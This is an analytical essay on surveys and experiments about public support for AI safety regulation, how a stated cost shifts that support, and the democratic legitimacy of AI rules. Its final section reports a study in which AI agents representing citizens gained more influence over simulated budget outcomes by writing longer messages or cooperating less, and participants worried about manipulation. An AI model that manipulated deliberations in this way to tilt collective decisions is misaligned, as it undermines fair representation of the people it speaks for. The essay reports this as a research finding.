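This is some of the most direct evidence that people who expect a personal benefit care less about safety rules. But the comparison left out people who expected equal amounts of good and bad, so it can't show whether hope weakens the preference or fear strengthens it. Annenberg's survey included such a group, and most of the difference there came from the pessimists. Expectations also weren't randomly assigned. And a "positive" personal effect of AI in warfare presumably means feeling better defended, unlike Dana's five hours.

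Lundgren and Tallberg also compared 1,632 people with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs, whom they call "elites", with 6,446 people who had none of these. Aiming regulation at safety had an effect on support that was 8.5 points smaller among elites. Elites may expect to gain more from AI, but part of the gap may also come from where they live. About 48% of Indian and 35% of Chinese participants had high incomes by their country's standards, compared with 13% or 14% in Germany, Britain and the United States. The elite group therefore probably includes many people from India and China, where participants in general cared less about safety.

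People with more education or income, however, agreed more strongly that AI requires regulation in general. If the elite gap is real, they want AI regulated at least as much as others do but are less insistent that the rules put safety first.

### Costs that follow "even if"

Several pollsters have named a drawback of regulation in the question itself. In September 2026, Quinnipiac University asked 1,202 American adults whether they supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development". Of those surveyed, 86% supported the requirement and 9% opposed it, with a margin of error of 3.5 points, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026).

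Many of these supporters expected to gain from AI. In the same poll, 34% of adults thought AI would do more good than harm in their day-to-day lives. Since 86% supported standards that would slow AI down, at least 20% of adults must have held both views. That means at least 59% of the people who expected AI to be good for them also supported the standards, and the true share could be much higher.

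But respondents may not have seen slower development as a cost. When Quinnipiac asked what US companies should do about the pace of AI, 30% said companies should stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and another 47% said companies should slow down. The phrase "even if it slows down AI development" describes something these 77% already want.

The remaining 23% are the people most likely to lose from a slowdown. If everyone who wanted a slowdown or a stop also supported the standards, only 9 points of the 86% support came from this group. The 9% who opposed the standards would then all belong to it too, and the rest of the group would have no opinion. So the result is compatible with an even split over the standards among people who don't want AI to slow down.

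Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, report a Gallup survey with a more balanced question, in which each option had a stated drawback. In it, 80% of US adults wanted the government to keep its safety and data-security rules for AI "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly". Only 9% preferred the fastest possible development even if that meant weaker rules. Gallup's partner was the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that promotes American technological leadership, so the sponsor had no obvious interest in finding support for a slowdown.

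Politicians often warn that strict rules would let China overtake the United States. Swartz reports that in an April 2026 Change Research poll of 2,702 registered voters, a majority preferred stricter rules even if they meant "potentially" giving up the lead to China. Support was lower among Republicans than Democrats, but more Republicans supported regulation than opposed it. In a March 2025 survey, most voters preferred stricter rules at home even if American companies became less competitive. Most also wanted the United States to keep its lead, so they were accepting the loss of something they valued.

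Some voters may have thought the United States had no lead to lose. Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that 36% of US adults believed China was more advanced than the United States in developing AI. The word "potentially" also let people hope that the United States would not lose its lead.

Comparing polls can't show how much a stated cost lowers support, because the polls differ in their rules, dates and samples. *AI Safety Toplines* (2025), from the American advocacy group Demand Progress, reports that 76% of adults would require companies to prove their systems safe before release. Its question mentioned no cost, yet support was 10 points lower than the 86% in Quinnipiac's poll, which mentioned a slowdown. Since support can't exceed 100%, mentioning the slowdown could have lowered support for Quinnipiac's standards by at most 14 points.

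### Priorities without a price

Other surveys show only what people consider important, though they are sometimes cited as evidence that people accept the cost of regulation. *Governments want to ease AI regulation for innovation, but do citizens agree?* (2025) describes a survey of 6,961 people in Brazil, Denmark, Japan, the Netherlands, South Africa and the United States. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and public values, asked them to pick the three aspects of life that AI regulation should protect. Human rights ranked first in every country, ahead of economic well-being and national security. Technological innovation also ranked fairly high, especially in Japan, South Africa and the United States.

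People in all six countries surveyed tended to disagree that technology companies should be free to develop AI without government restrictions. They also tended to agree that governments should regulate only high-risk systems, and many were ambivalent about the questions on regulation. These answers fit support for targeted rules better than support for regulation whatever its downsides. The survey didn't mention any downsides, so it can't show how much innovation people would give up to protect human rights.

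AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) likewise found that eight in ten Americans want the government to prioritise protecting workers and keeping AI under human control, but it is easier to endorse a priority than to accept its cost.

How strongly people appear to prioritize safety also depends on how researchers measure it. In Quinnipiac's poll, 81% said safety should come before innovation, while Americans in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment chose the safety proposal about 65% of the time. Participants in the experiment had two other features to consider, and 44% of the Americans failed the attention check. Careless answers push the result towards 50%, so 65% probably understates how many people prefer safety. But 81% may overstate it, because few people like to say that safety comes second.

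### Eight questions from an advocacy group

The AI Policy Institute asked likely US voters eight questions about federal oversight of advanced AI. Five offered a choice between two approaches, and three each asked their opinion of a single proposal.

| Question | For oversight | For the alternative, or opposed |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Focus on safety review or on AI's opportunities | 69% | 19% |
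| Formal review, as for new drugs, or a light touch | 68% | 20% |
| Required or voluntary review | 65% | 22% |
| Standards led by government or by companies | 62% | 24% |
| Mandatory safety testing before release | 71% | 13% |
| Formal review before release | 65% | 19% |
| National-security testing by the federal government | 59% | 23% |

The institute concludes that support persists across framings. But the questions also describe different policies, so the range in support, from 59% to 78%, combines the effects of wording and policy. Support was lowest for a proposal presented without an alternative. For formal review, support was 65% when the proposal was presented alone and 68% when people could choose a light-touch approach instead, a difference well within the margin of error.

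The institute's description of its main question doesn't support its claim that most of its questions set each option against "its strongest objection". The option with mandatory standards mentioned bioweapons and AI that escapes human control, while the option without regulation made users responsible for illegal activity. The report's introduction mentions faster drug discovery as a reason to avoid early rules, but its description of the options doesn't. The choice between safety review and AI's opportunities comes closest to weighing a rule against what people might lose, and people preferred safety review by 50 points.

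The institute has an interest in such results. In a press release about an earlier poll, AI Policy Institute's *Poll*, it describes its core mission as demonstrating "that the general public has valid concerns about the future of AI". That is a reason to pay more attention to the wording than to the exact percentages, but it doesn't make the figures wrong. Quinnipiac and Gallup found at least as much support with their own questions.

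Support for a ban can depend on the alternative people are offered. In the institute's questions about local data centres, described earlier, support for a ban fell by a third, from 57% to 38%, when the data centre came with safeguards. These included safety requirements, transparency rules and retraining for workers, so people worried about dangerous AI and people worried about jobs both had a reason to change their minds.

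When safeguards were offered, 47% chose to allow the data centre. AI Policy Institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026) calls this "majority support", although it is less than half. In another question, 73% preferred a data centre with safeguards to one without, but respondents couldn't choose to have no data centre.

### What happens when researchers vary the cost?

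*Public Support for technology regulation* (Kuo and Gallego, 2023) tested how a stated cost affects support in a survey experiment with 3,500 people each in Germany, France, Italy, Sweden and Poland. The survey covered six policies, including more power for workers over new technology, limits on monitoring staff, and stricter rules for companies such as Uber and Airbnb.

Each person read one of four versions of the questions:

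- the policy alone
- the policy and the people it could protect
- the policy and what it could cost
- the policy with both the protection and the cost

One policy that would directly affect a bookkeeper like Dana would increase taxes and regulation for firms that use software, robots or algorithms for work such as translation, accounting and customer service. The version with a protective argument included the claim that this could protect the people who do that work. The version with a cost included the warning that it "could raise the prices of these services". For other policies, the stated cost was slower economic growth, a less competitive country or worse service for customers.

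Mentioning a policy's cost reduced support, while mentioning the people it would protect increased support slightly. When people read both arguments, the two effects added up, and support ended up lower than with no argument because the cost argument had the larger effect. The results were very similar in all five countries. Overall, people still supported more regulation of technology.

Kuo and Gallego also looked for signs of self-interest. People in occupations at greater risk from technology were no more supportive of the policies, and hearing that a policy would protect threatened workers had no clear extra effect on them. People who felt more threatened were somewhat more supportive. So feeling threatened seems to matter more than working in an at-risk occupation, although people who already dislike new technology may also be quicker to feel threatened by it.

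None of these policies was a safety rule for frontier AI, and the survey took place in March and April 2023, when few people had much experience with chatbots. Gallego and Kuo's survey in *Preferences over AI Regulation* is closer to the present debate. They ran it from April to August 2024 in China, Germany, India, Japan, Britain and the United States, and tested arguments about AI's risks, the costs of regulation, and ways to manage AI without the government. The policies covered data privacy, misinformation, security, discrimination and the replacement of workers.

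All three kinds of argument could change support for regulation in most of the countries. Arguments about costs reduced support the most in most policy areas. The conference abstract doesn't give the size of the effects, so the drop could be 3 points or 20.

Gallego and Kuo conclude that drawing attention to costs can reduce people's concern about AI, but their result is about support for regulation. Someone could be just as worried as before and still decide that a particular rule is too expensive. That person might support a cheaper rule, while someone who has stopped worrying might not want any.

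In the previous section's experiments, good news about AI reduced support for regulation only slightly, if at all. A stated cost may reduce support more because it concerns the regulation itself. Someone can expect great benefits from AI and still support an audit bill, as long as nobody tells them that the bill would hinder those benefits.

### How can a majority survive a cost that lowers support?

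The polls measure how many people support a rule after hearing about a cost, while the experiments measure how much hearing about the cost reduces support. If support falls from 85% to 70%, the cost has changed many people's minds, but a large majority still supports the rule.

Dana's calculation shows why the same public might keep supporting an audit but stop supporting a ban. Suppose that, when nobody mentions a cost, 80% of people in her country support the audit bill and 60% support a ban on more powerful systems. A pollster then tells them that the audit would take away a tenth of the benefit they expect from AI and the ban would take away all of it. If everyone values the averted harm as Dana does, supporters of the audit will stop supporting it if they expect more than 25 units of benefit, and supporters of the ban will do so if they expect more than 5.

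If 15% of the audit's supporters expect more than 25 units from AI, support for it falls by 12 points, to 68%. If half of the ban's supporters expect more than 5 units, support for it falls by 30 points, to 30%. These results depend on how much people expect from AI, and surveys suggest that few expect a lot. But the ban is at a disadvantage either way, because it starts with less support and people lose more under it.

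The wording used to introduce a cost probably affects support too. "Even if" presents the cost as something a reasonable person might accept, and Quinnipiac's question put the safety standards first. A separate sentence warning that a policy could slow economic growth, as in some of Kuo and Gallego's questions, sounds more like an argument against the policy. None of these studies compared the two wordings for the same rule and cost.

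The questions also give no amounts. "Slows down AI development" could mean a delay of a week or ten years, so respondents have to assume a length. Someone who supports the standards after imagining a short delay might oppose them if the question specified five years, and someone who opposes them for fear of a long delay might accept a few weeks.

### Who pays in these questions?

The table shows the costs that researchers named and who would bear them most directly.

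| Survey | Stated cost of the rule | Who would bear it |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University | slower AI development | AI companies |
| Vigers and Lall | slower development of AI capabilities | AI companies |
| Swartz, March 2025 | less competitive American companies | companies |
| Swartz, April 2026 | possible loss of the lead to China | the country |
| Kuo and Gallego, some policies | slower growth, less competitive economy | the country |
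| Kuo and Gallego, other policies | higher prices or worse service | customers |

A rule that slows AI companies down can also delay benefits for everyone else. Dana may get her bookkeeping software later, and a patient may wait longer for a treatment. But the question doesn't mention these delays, so many people may think only of the companies. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, so a rule that inconvenienced those leaders might even have seemed attractive.

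The price rises in Kuo and Gallego's experiment come closest to a personal cost, since most respondents buy things online and many use services such as Uber. But respondents could still have been thinking of other customers or of the economy as a whole. Comparing the policies with price rises to those with slower growth wouldn't show whether personal cost mattered, because the policies also differed. A tax on online retailers and more power for trade unions would probably divide people differently even if both had the same cost.

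Polling on data centres suggests that people respond to effects on their own finances. Rainey Center, an American think tank, read voters eight arguments for building data centres and asked whether each made them more or less likely to support construction. Arguments about taxes, jobs and inflation did better than one about national security and China. People aren't very good at reporting what persuades them, and these were arguments for construction, not warnings about the cost of a safety rule. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that voters who would risk America's lead over China in AI for the sake of regulation would also accept higher bills.

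None of these surveys told people that an AI safety rule would delay their own medical treatment, make them lose working hours or add a given amount to their household's bills. The surveys show that support for safety rules holds when people are asked to accept slower progress from AI companies and, in the United States, a risk to the country's lead. They don't show whether it would hold if people were told what they would personally lose, as Dana would be if the audit bill came with a date for her software.

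The missing question about the cost of regulation matters most for medicine. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 US adults for the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that called for a pause in AI development in 2023. Of the respondents, 83% said curing diseases was a good reason to develop "Expert-level AI", meaning systems that work independently and match skilled human experts at many tasks. No other benefit was chosen by as many people. Just under two thirds of respondents also supported an immediate pause in the development of advanced AI until developers prove it safe.

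Close to half of all adults, at least, must have said they want both the cures and the pause. The survey included no question about which they would choose if the pause delayed a cure, including one for a disease they have.

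## What do the findings mean for the democratic legitimacy of frontier AI rules?

Suppose Dana's parliament passes the audit bill after a poll finds that 80% of the public supports it. Dana opposed it because she expected to gain more from her software than from the audit, and the software will now arrive months late. Rules have democratic legitimacy when they are made in a way that gives citizens good reason to accept them as their own. The audit law therefore has democratic legitimacy if Dana has good reason to accept it even though it leaves her worse off. The poll alone isn't such a reason. If the pollster never mentioned the delay, she could also object that her neighbours approved of a different law from the one that passed.

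### Influence, procedure and results

Fritz Scharpf distinguished two grounds for accepting a government's decisions in *Governing in Europe* (1999). Input legitimacy comes from citizens' influence over the decisions, and output legitimacy from how well the decisions serve them. Vivien Schmidt added throughput legitimacy in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (2013), which depends on whether the decision-making process is open, competent, accountable and fair to the groups affected. She argued that a good process can't make up for a lack of influence or poor results, but that a corrupt or secretive one can undermine both input and output legitimacy.

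| Ground | What would give Dana a reason to accept the law | What a poll can add |
|---|---|---|
| Influence (input) | She can help vote out the members who passed it | How people answer one wording of the question |
| Fair procedure (throughput) | Parliament published the draft, heard objections and gave reasons | Whether people think the process was fair |
| Good results (output) | The audits catch dangerous systems without needless delay | Whether people expect the audits to work |

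A poll is some evidence of what citizens want, but it gives them no control. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, most voters preferred safety standards to a ban, but most also preferred a ban to no regulation. Whether a majority backed a ban therefore depended on which alternative the pollster offered. Party leaders also choose what parliament votes on, but unlike pollsters, they can be voted out at the next election.

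Matching public opinion doesn't by itself make AI rules democratic. Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that Chinese policy matches what people there want in one respect, since both favour government authority over self-regulation by companies. But Chinese citizens couldn't replace the government if it changed course.

Some researchers propose a similar shortcut for AI systems themselves, which is to collect the public's moral judgements and build the systems to follow them. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, a philosophy paper, argues that this doesn't give people who disagree a good political reason to accept what the system decides, even though it looks democratic and everyone affected could in principle take part.

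Whether people *believe* a rule is legitimate is a separate matter, which surveys can measure. Lundgren and Tallberg mainly address this kind of legitimacy when they argue that people are more likely to trust and comply with rules that match public preferences. But people may support a rule made through a bad process or distrust one made through a good process.

### How far is American policy from American opinion?

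AP-NORC polled 2,140 US adults on 24–28 September 2026. It found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 8% thought it was developing too slowly, and about a quarter were content with the pace. Most Democrats (76%) and most Republicans (54%) said it was too fast. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports almost the same figure for February, 63%, even though Pew also let people answer "not sure" and 16% did. The majority therefore doesn't seem to depend on pressing undecided people for an answer.

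The day after AP-NORC finished, President Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the administration's new name for AI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as a one-page voluntary pact that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding". *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) quotes the vice president praising the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

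The table compares federal policy with the September polls and the AI Policy Institute's June survey of likely voters.

| Subject | Opinion | Federal policy |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of development | 64% say too fast | The president opposes a slowdown |
| Safety standards | 86% would require companies to meet independent standards | Companies promise controls and audits voluntarily |
| Testing before release | 71% favour mandatory testing | Developers can give the government early access voluntarily |

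The public and the administration both want outside checks on AI companies, and disagree mainly about whether to make them compulsory. The gap on the pace of development is harder to judge, because someone can think AI is moving too fast without wanting the government to slow it down. The polls also came too early to show what people think of the accord. Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that the companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of December. If the companies keep their promises, some of the people who wanted compulsory standards may be satisfied.

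An elected president may depart from the polls, and voters can judge the results later, but the accord gives citizens little power over the companies. The political philosophers Eva Erman and Markus Furendal argued in *The democratization of global AI governance and the role of tech companies* (2022) that companies can make AI governance more transparent and accountable but lack the right kind of authority to make it democratic. Dana might well learn more about a company's systems from an outside audit. But if the company later dropped the audits, she would have no vote on its decision, and the accord would give her no law to appeal to. The accord's defenders can reply that it is a first step. Basu notes that it refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations", and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who signed it, called it only "a start".

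The government's arrangements for testing new models raise more doubts about procedure. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) explains that a June 2026 executive order directed a group led by the National Security Agency to design a framework in which developers give the government access to their models for up to 30 days before release. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, says the administration reportedly completed this voluntary framework in early August but declined to publish it. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reports that companies working with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were unsure whether they could submit them. Some feared that customers would switch to rivals' models that seemed to have government approval.

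Secrecy can be justified for the tests themselves, since publishing them might help developers prepare for them or help attackers find weaknesses. Secrecy is much harder to justify for the basic terms, such as which models qualify and what happens when a model does badly, because citizens can't judge whether a process is fair without knowing how it works.

### Are governments and parties ignoring voters?

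Lundgren and Tallberg claim that AI policy is systematically out of line with what citizens want. They compare each power's approach with the preferences in their seven-country experiment, where people on average favoured safety over innovation, governments over companies, and international rules over national ones. They judge that the European Union's approach is closest to these preferences and the American approach is furthest from them, even when compared only with what Americans want.

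For the United States, their own results support this on two of the three points. Americans preferred safety to innovation and government authority to company authority, but had no clear preference between national and international rules, so a national approach doesn't go against their wishes. The comparison also reduces each country's policy to three labels, and people rated even the less popular kinds of proposal above the midpoint. Americans may therefore mildly prefer a different policy without finding the present one unacceptable.

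Battiston and colleagues found that 64% of people in their comparison group in late 2024 wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation, but parties in Europe and the United States hardly mentioned these subjects in their programmes or social media posts. The researchers warn that this unmet demand could widen the gap between voters and the people they elect.

Parties had reasons to keep quiet about AI. Nobody knew who would gain and who would lose from it, so it was unclear which voters to appeal to. Battiston and colleagues also cite an experiment by Borwein and colleagues in which promising to protect workers helped candidates less when technology threatened jobs than when companies were moving them abroad.

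Their description of parties as silent on AI no longer fits the United States. By October 2026, data centres had become prominent in major midterm races, according to *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (Associated Press, in Fortune, 2026). Voters still had no obvious party to turn to. In AP-NORC's poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% said neither party could be trusted to do a good job. Only 31% approved of how Trump was handling AI, but someone who wants stricter rules may doubt that voting against him would lead to them.

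People can agree that AI needs rules but disagree about who should write them. In a Fox News poll, only about one in ten voters wanted no regulation, but the rest were divided over who should be in charge. Men and people aged 65 and over tended to prefer Congress, while women and younger voters tended to think the technology industry should monitor itself. Only 11% chose the president.

### Broad support, few signatures

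Politicians could reply that voters want AI rules but don't care about them very much. About 43% of Battiston and colleagues' respondents said they would sign a petition on AI, but about 3% of all respondents did.

The gap between 43% and 3% makes people seem to care less than they do. Respondents said early on which petition they would sign, but they got the link only on the last screen, after further questions, because the polling company did not allow the researchers to offer it straight away. Respondents then had to leave the survey and sign on another website. The researchers calculated that the same rate across the whole population would produce 6.8 million signatures in the United States, 3.3 million in Germany and 1.8 million in Italy. These totals are unrealistic because no real petition reaches everyone, but they show that 3% is not a trivial share.

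Other signs of interest were stronger. In the follow-up survey about two months later, around 40% said they had read at least one article or blog post about AI or automation, and 25% had looked up a political leader's position. But people who agreed to a second survey on the subject were probably more interested than most.

Weak feelings matter more for predicting what politicians will do than for judging what they ought to do. A government can safely ignore a majority that never acts, especially if a few companies lobby hard on the other side. But Dana's vote counts as much as that of someone who thinks about AI every day, even if she feels less strongly. The case for enacting a rule does become weaker if the majority stops supporting it once they have to give something up. We can't tell from the petitions whether that would happen, since signing one took only a little time.

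### Does fear for jobs weaken trust in democracy?

People may also stay passive because they doubt politics can help. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* reports such doubt among majorities of every age group and education level, although Republicans were divided.

An experiment by Granulo, Raff and Fuchs (2026), reported in *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement*, suggests that expecting AI to destroy jobs reduces democratic legitimacy. The researchers first analysed a survey of 37,079 people in 38 European countries. People who thought AI would replace more jobs than it created were less satisfied with democracy and less politically engaged with technology, even after adjusting for political views, attitudes to technology and social background. According to ScienceBlog's *Why Fears About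 Job Loss Could Destroy Democracy*, the data came from 2021 and the average answer was only mildly pessimistic, at 3.16 on a five-point scale, just above the midpoint.

The researchers then had 1,202 people in Britain read about a future in which AI causes either a net loss or a net gain of jobs. Those who read about job losses reported a greater loss of trust in democracy and were less willing to engage politically with AI's development. The researchers repeated the study with 1,200 Americans and got the same result.

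ScienceBlog reports that the effect was "very large", whereas the messages about AI described earlier had small effects on support for regulation. One possible reason is that participants were judging an imagined future rather than democracy as it is today. The experiment also compared a bad future with a good one and had no group that read neither, so it can't show how much of the difference came from pessimism lowering trust and how much from optimism raising it.

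Battiston and colleagues, by contrast, found that their pessimistic speech had no significant effect on people's willingness to sign a petition, while their optimistic speech reduced it. The pessimistic speech also promised that the government would protect workers. Bad news may discourage people less when it comes with an offer of help, though neither study tested this.

Granulo suggests a similar remedy in LMU Munich's *Perception of AI influences attitudes toward democracy*, which is to tell people that AI's effect on jobs is not fixed and that democratic choices can shape it. The message would have to be true. If the accord remained the main check on the companies and nobody outside government could read the testing framework, Dana would have some reason to doubt it. Simply assuring her that AI will create jobs would be worse, because any trust in democracy she gained would rest on a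 forecast that could be wrong.

### May people who gain impose risks on people who don't?

People who expect to gain from AI might vote for looser rules that put others in danger. By one argument, their support can't make those rules legitimate, because private gain doesn't entitle anyone to put other people at risk.

Suppose 1,000 people vote on whether to repeal the audit law. Repeal would give 600 of them 10 units of benefit each through faster software. The other 400 would gain nothing and lose an average of 12 units each from the extra danger. If everyone votes for their own interests, repeal wins by 600 to 400. The winners gain 6,000 units and the losers lose 4,800, so the winners could compensate the losers in full and still keep 2 units each. But if each loser lost 20 units, the total loss would be 8,000, and repeal would still win by the same margin.

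The best reply is that democracies don't inspect voters' motives. Secret ballots make it impossible, and it would be dangerous to try. People on every side of the AI debate have something to gain, so a test for selfishness would disqualify not only Dana when she votes for her five hours, but also a bookkeeper who wants a ban to save her job and a patient who hopes for a cure.

The reply successfully defends Dana's right to vote as she likes, but it doesn't show that a majority may do anything it likes. Constitutions protect people from majorities whatever the majority's motives, and a rule that endangered a minority for trivial reasons would be objectionable even if everyone had voted for it out of principle. The argument works better as a claim about the 400. They have a complaint if they bear a serious risk without a fair say, protection or compensation, though compensation can't make up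 for a death as it can for lost wages.

Many of the people at risk from frontier AI cannot vote for the governments that regulate it. For example, a system released in California could help someone start an epidemic in Kenya, where people do not elect the US Congress. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance* (2022), Erman and Furendal treat AI governance as global and argue that it needs at least a minimum of democracy. They criticise judging it only by whether it avoids bad outcomes, and conclude that much of the existing global governance of AI lacks properties that legitimacy requires. On their view, a large American majority in favour of a rule could at most make it legitimate for Americans.

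Public support for this position is uneven. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, people in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international to national regulation. Chinese participants preferred national regulation and Americans had no clear preference, so participants from the two leading AI powers were the least inclined to share authority. However, the Program for Public Consultation found that large majorities of both Republicans and Democrats favoured a treaty on large-scale AI when asked about one directly.

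For now, the argument applies to few people. Most surveys have found only a weak link between expecting to gain from AI and opposing safety rules, and at least 59% of the Americans who told Quinnipiac that AI would do them more good than harm also wanted independent standards. The argument would matter more if pollsters or politicians told people what they would lose under a rule.

### When does persuasion become manipulation?

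Companies advertise what AI can do and campaigners publicise its dangers, so opinions about AI rules are partly a result of persuasion. Governments can still legitimately act on those opinions. All politics involves persuasion, so a democracy that ignored every opinion someone had tried to influence would have to ignore public opinion altogether.

The measured effects are also too small to explain majority support. In Battiston and colleagues' experiment, most people wanted politicians to intervene, whichever speech they read and even if they read none. Two months later, the researchers could no longer detect a difference between the groups. A single speech is a poor model of a months-long campaign, but people in the comparison group had also spent years hearing about AI from both sides.

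Small effects can still decide a close vote. A message that lowers support by 2 points would defeat a ban backed by 51% of voters, but not an audit requirement backed by 80%. Some people are also easier to sway than others. *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* argues that the success of political appeals depends on what people already believe about AI's economic effects. In its survey, 37.5% expected mainly harm, 33.5% expected AI to complement workers and bring at least some benefits to firms and consumers, 12% doubted it would have much effect, and 17% were highly uncertain. A campaign might most easily persuade the uncertain group, because they have fewer beliefs for its message to contradict.

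Legitimacy depends on how a campaign persuades. It manipulates people if it relies on false claims or hides who is paying. Engagious, the consultancy that tested scripts on focus groups, replaced warnings that conservatives found unconvincing with an account of a real incident. The account was meant to persuade, but listeners could check it and decide how much it mattered. Companies can argue openly too. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* argues for national rules by appealing to public accountability, independent oversight and representative government. OpenAI has an obvious interest in what those rules contain, but anyone can read the proposal and respond to it.

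Companies can also influence rules without persuading the public. An earlier draft of the June executive order would have given the government 90 days to review new models, and the signed version gave it 30. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* cites a consultant's account that Trump delayed signing the stricter draft after objections from the industry, including from his former AI adviser David Sacks. This is one person's account, and officials may have had other reasons for the change. But if the account is right, private lobbying shortened the review by two thirds, while the speeches in the experiment moved public opinion by a few points. Lobbying records are therefore probably a better place than advertisements to look for undue influence on AI rules.

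### Should poorly informed opinions count for less?

Most people know little about how AI works. Battiston and colleagues asked people how chatbots such as ChatGPT operate and gave them three options: prediction techniques, a fixed set of rules, or a form of intelligence that replicates the human brain. Only 24% correctly chose prediction, although a right answer could earn them half a euro or half a dollar. Random guessing would have produced about 33%, which means many people held a mistaken belief and were not just guessing.

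Experience may not correct such mistakes. Rutgers researchers surveyed 5,154 US adults in July 2026 and concluded that using AI seems to increase people's confidence considerably faster than their knowledge. If so, the growing number of people who use chatbots every day could become surer of their views on AI rules without becoming much better informed.

The findings don't justify leaving AI rules to experts. Voters know little about most subjects, but they don't need to know how a drug works to decide that companies should test it before selling it. Technical knowledge matters more for choosing the tests than for deciding how much risk to accept. Experts have no special authority over how to weigh Dana's five hours against someone else's safety, and many of them also stand to gain from AI.

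Giving more weight to informed opinions probably wouldn't weaken the case for regulation. In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, people who answered three factual questions about AI correctly were more likely than others to agree that it requires regulation. In the survey by McClain and colleagues, experts worried about weak government regulation almost as often as the public did. But the priorities might change, because Lundgren and Tallberg's well-educated, well-paid "elite" participants cared less about putting safety first and more strongly preferred governments to companies as rule-makers.

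A more democratic answer to ignorance is to help people learn before they decide. One way is a citizens' assembly, in which a group of ordinary people hears evidence, questions experts and discusses what to recommend. Such assemblies follow the tradition of deliberative democracy, in which collective decisions are legitimate because people exchange reasons before making them. Jürgen Habermas, the tradition's best-known theorist, wanted the better argument to prevail over coercion and bargaining power.

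In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) review research on deliberation and note that people with more status, information or confidence tend to dominate discussions. Including people with different ways of thinking can help a group reach better decisions, but it helps less as the problem becomes larger and more complex. But they also cite evidence that more people are willing to deliberate than is usually assumed, partly because they are dissatisfied with ordinary politics. Scale is the harder problem, since an assembly takes up its members' time and most citizens never sit on one.

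### Could AI agents speak for citizens?

Anthis and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, tested whether AI agents could take part in such discussions on people's behalf. In their experiment, 746 Americans each went through three processes in random order. Each process divided a budget among four priorities on a topic in AI safety. On privacy, for instance, the priorities included limits on government surveillance and consent for the use of personal data.

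In one process, an AI agent interviewed the participant and then argued for their views in a discussion with four other agents representing simulated people. In another, the participant joined the discussion directly. In the third, a single AI model interviewed the participant and wrote the budget, taking four simulated interviews into account.

| Process | Average satisfaction (1 to 10) |
|---|---|
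| Taking part directly | 7.6 |
| Represented by an agent | 6.9 |
| Single AI model | 6.1 |

According to the abstract, the agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single model and direct participation. That figure matches the results of one questionnaire, but the reported effects imply about 58% when participants compared the three processes side by side, and only 40% for the ratings they gave during the discussions. The result for fairness was stronger, as participants rated being represented by an agent almost as fair as taking part themselves. The small difference could be due to chance.

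Fairness ratings measure whether people believe a process is legitimate, but another part of the study gives reason to doubt that it would be. In 5,947 discussions between agents representing simulated people, an agent pulled the final budget closer to its own side's wishes when it was instructed to write longer messages or cooperate less, or when it spoke later. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 also had more influence than those running on any of the four other models. If Dana used a free AI agent and her employer used a better one, her employer would have more say. In the human study, 80% of participants were moderately or extremely worried about manipulation.

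Being represented by an agent also gives people less chance to change their minds. Participants' own preferred budgets shifted by an average of 15.4 points when they took part directly and 13.9 when an agent spoke for them. The difference is small, but learning from a discussion is one of the main reasons to hold one. None of the discussions included a second human, so the experiment can't show whether agents would do as well as an ordinary citizens' assembly. When asked to imagine choosing between the two, participants split evenly.

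Anthis and colleagues recommend using agents to extend human participation rather than replace it. Agents could help people contribute to far more decisions than they have time for, including technical ones. But the company or government running the process would still choose the topics, options and models, and could ignore the result. The agents would give citizens influence only if the organizer had to act on the result or explain publicly why it didn't.

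The task also affected how much disagreement the researchers found. Before the budget experiments, they ran 1,000 discussions in which agents drafted a policy in words, and the agents agreed at the earliest opportunity every time. General statements easily satisfied the simulated people they represented. Disagreement persisted only when the agents had to divide a fixed budget, so that more money for one priority meant less for another. Simulated people are weak evidence about real ones, but polls on AI rules similarly show near-unanimous support for safety when nobody has to give anything up. A citizens' assembly on the audit bill would therefore need to discuss how long the audits would delay Dana's software and how much danger a shorter audit would miss.
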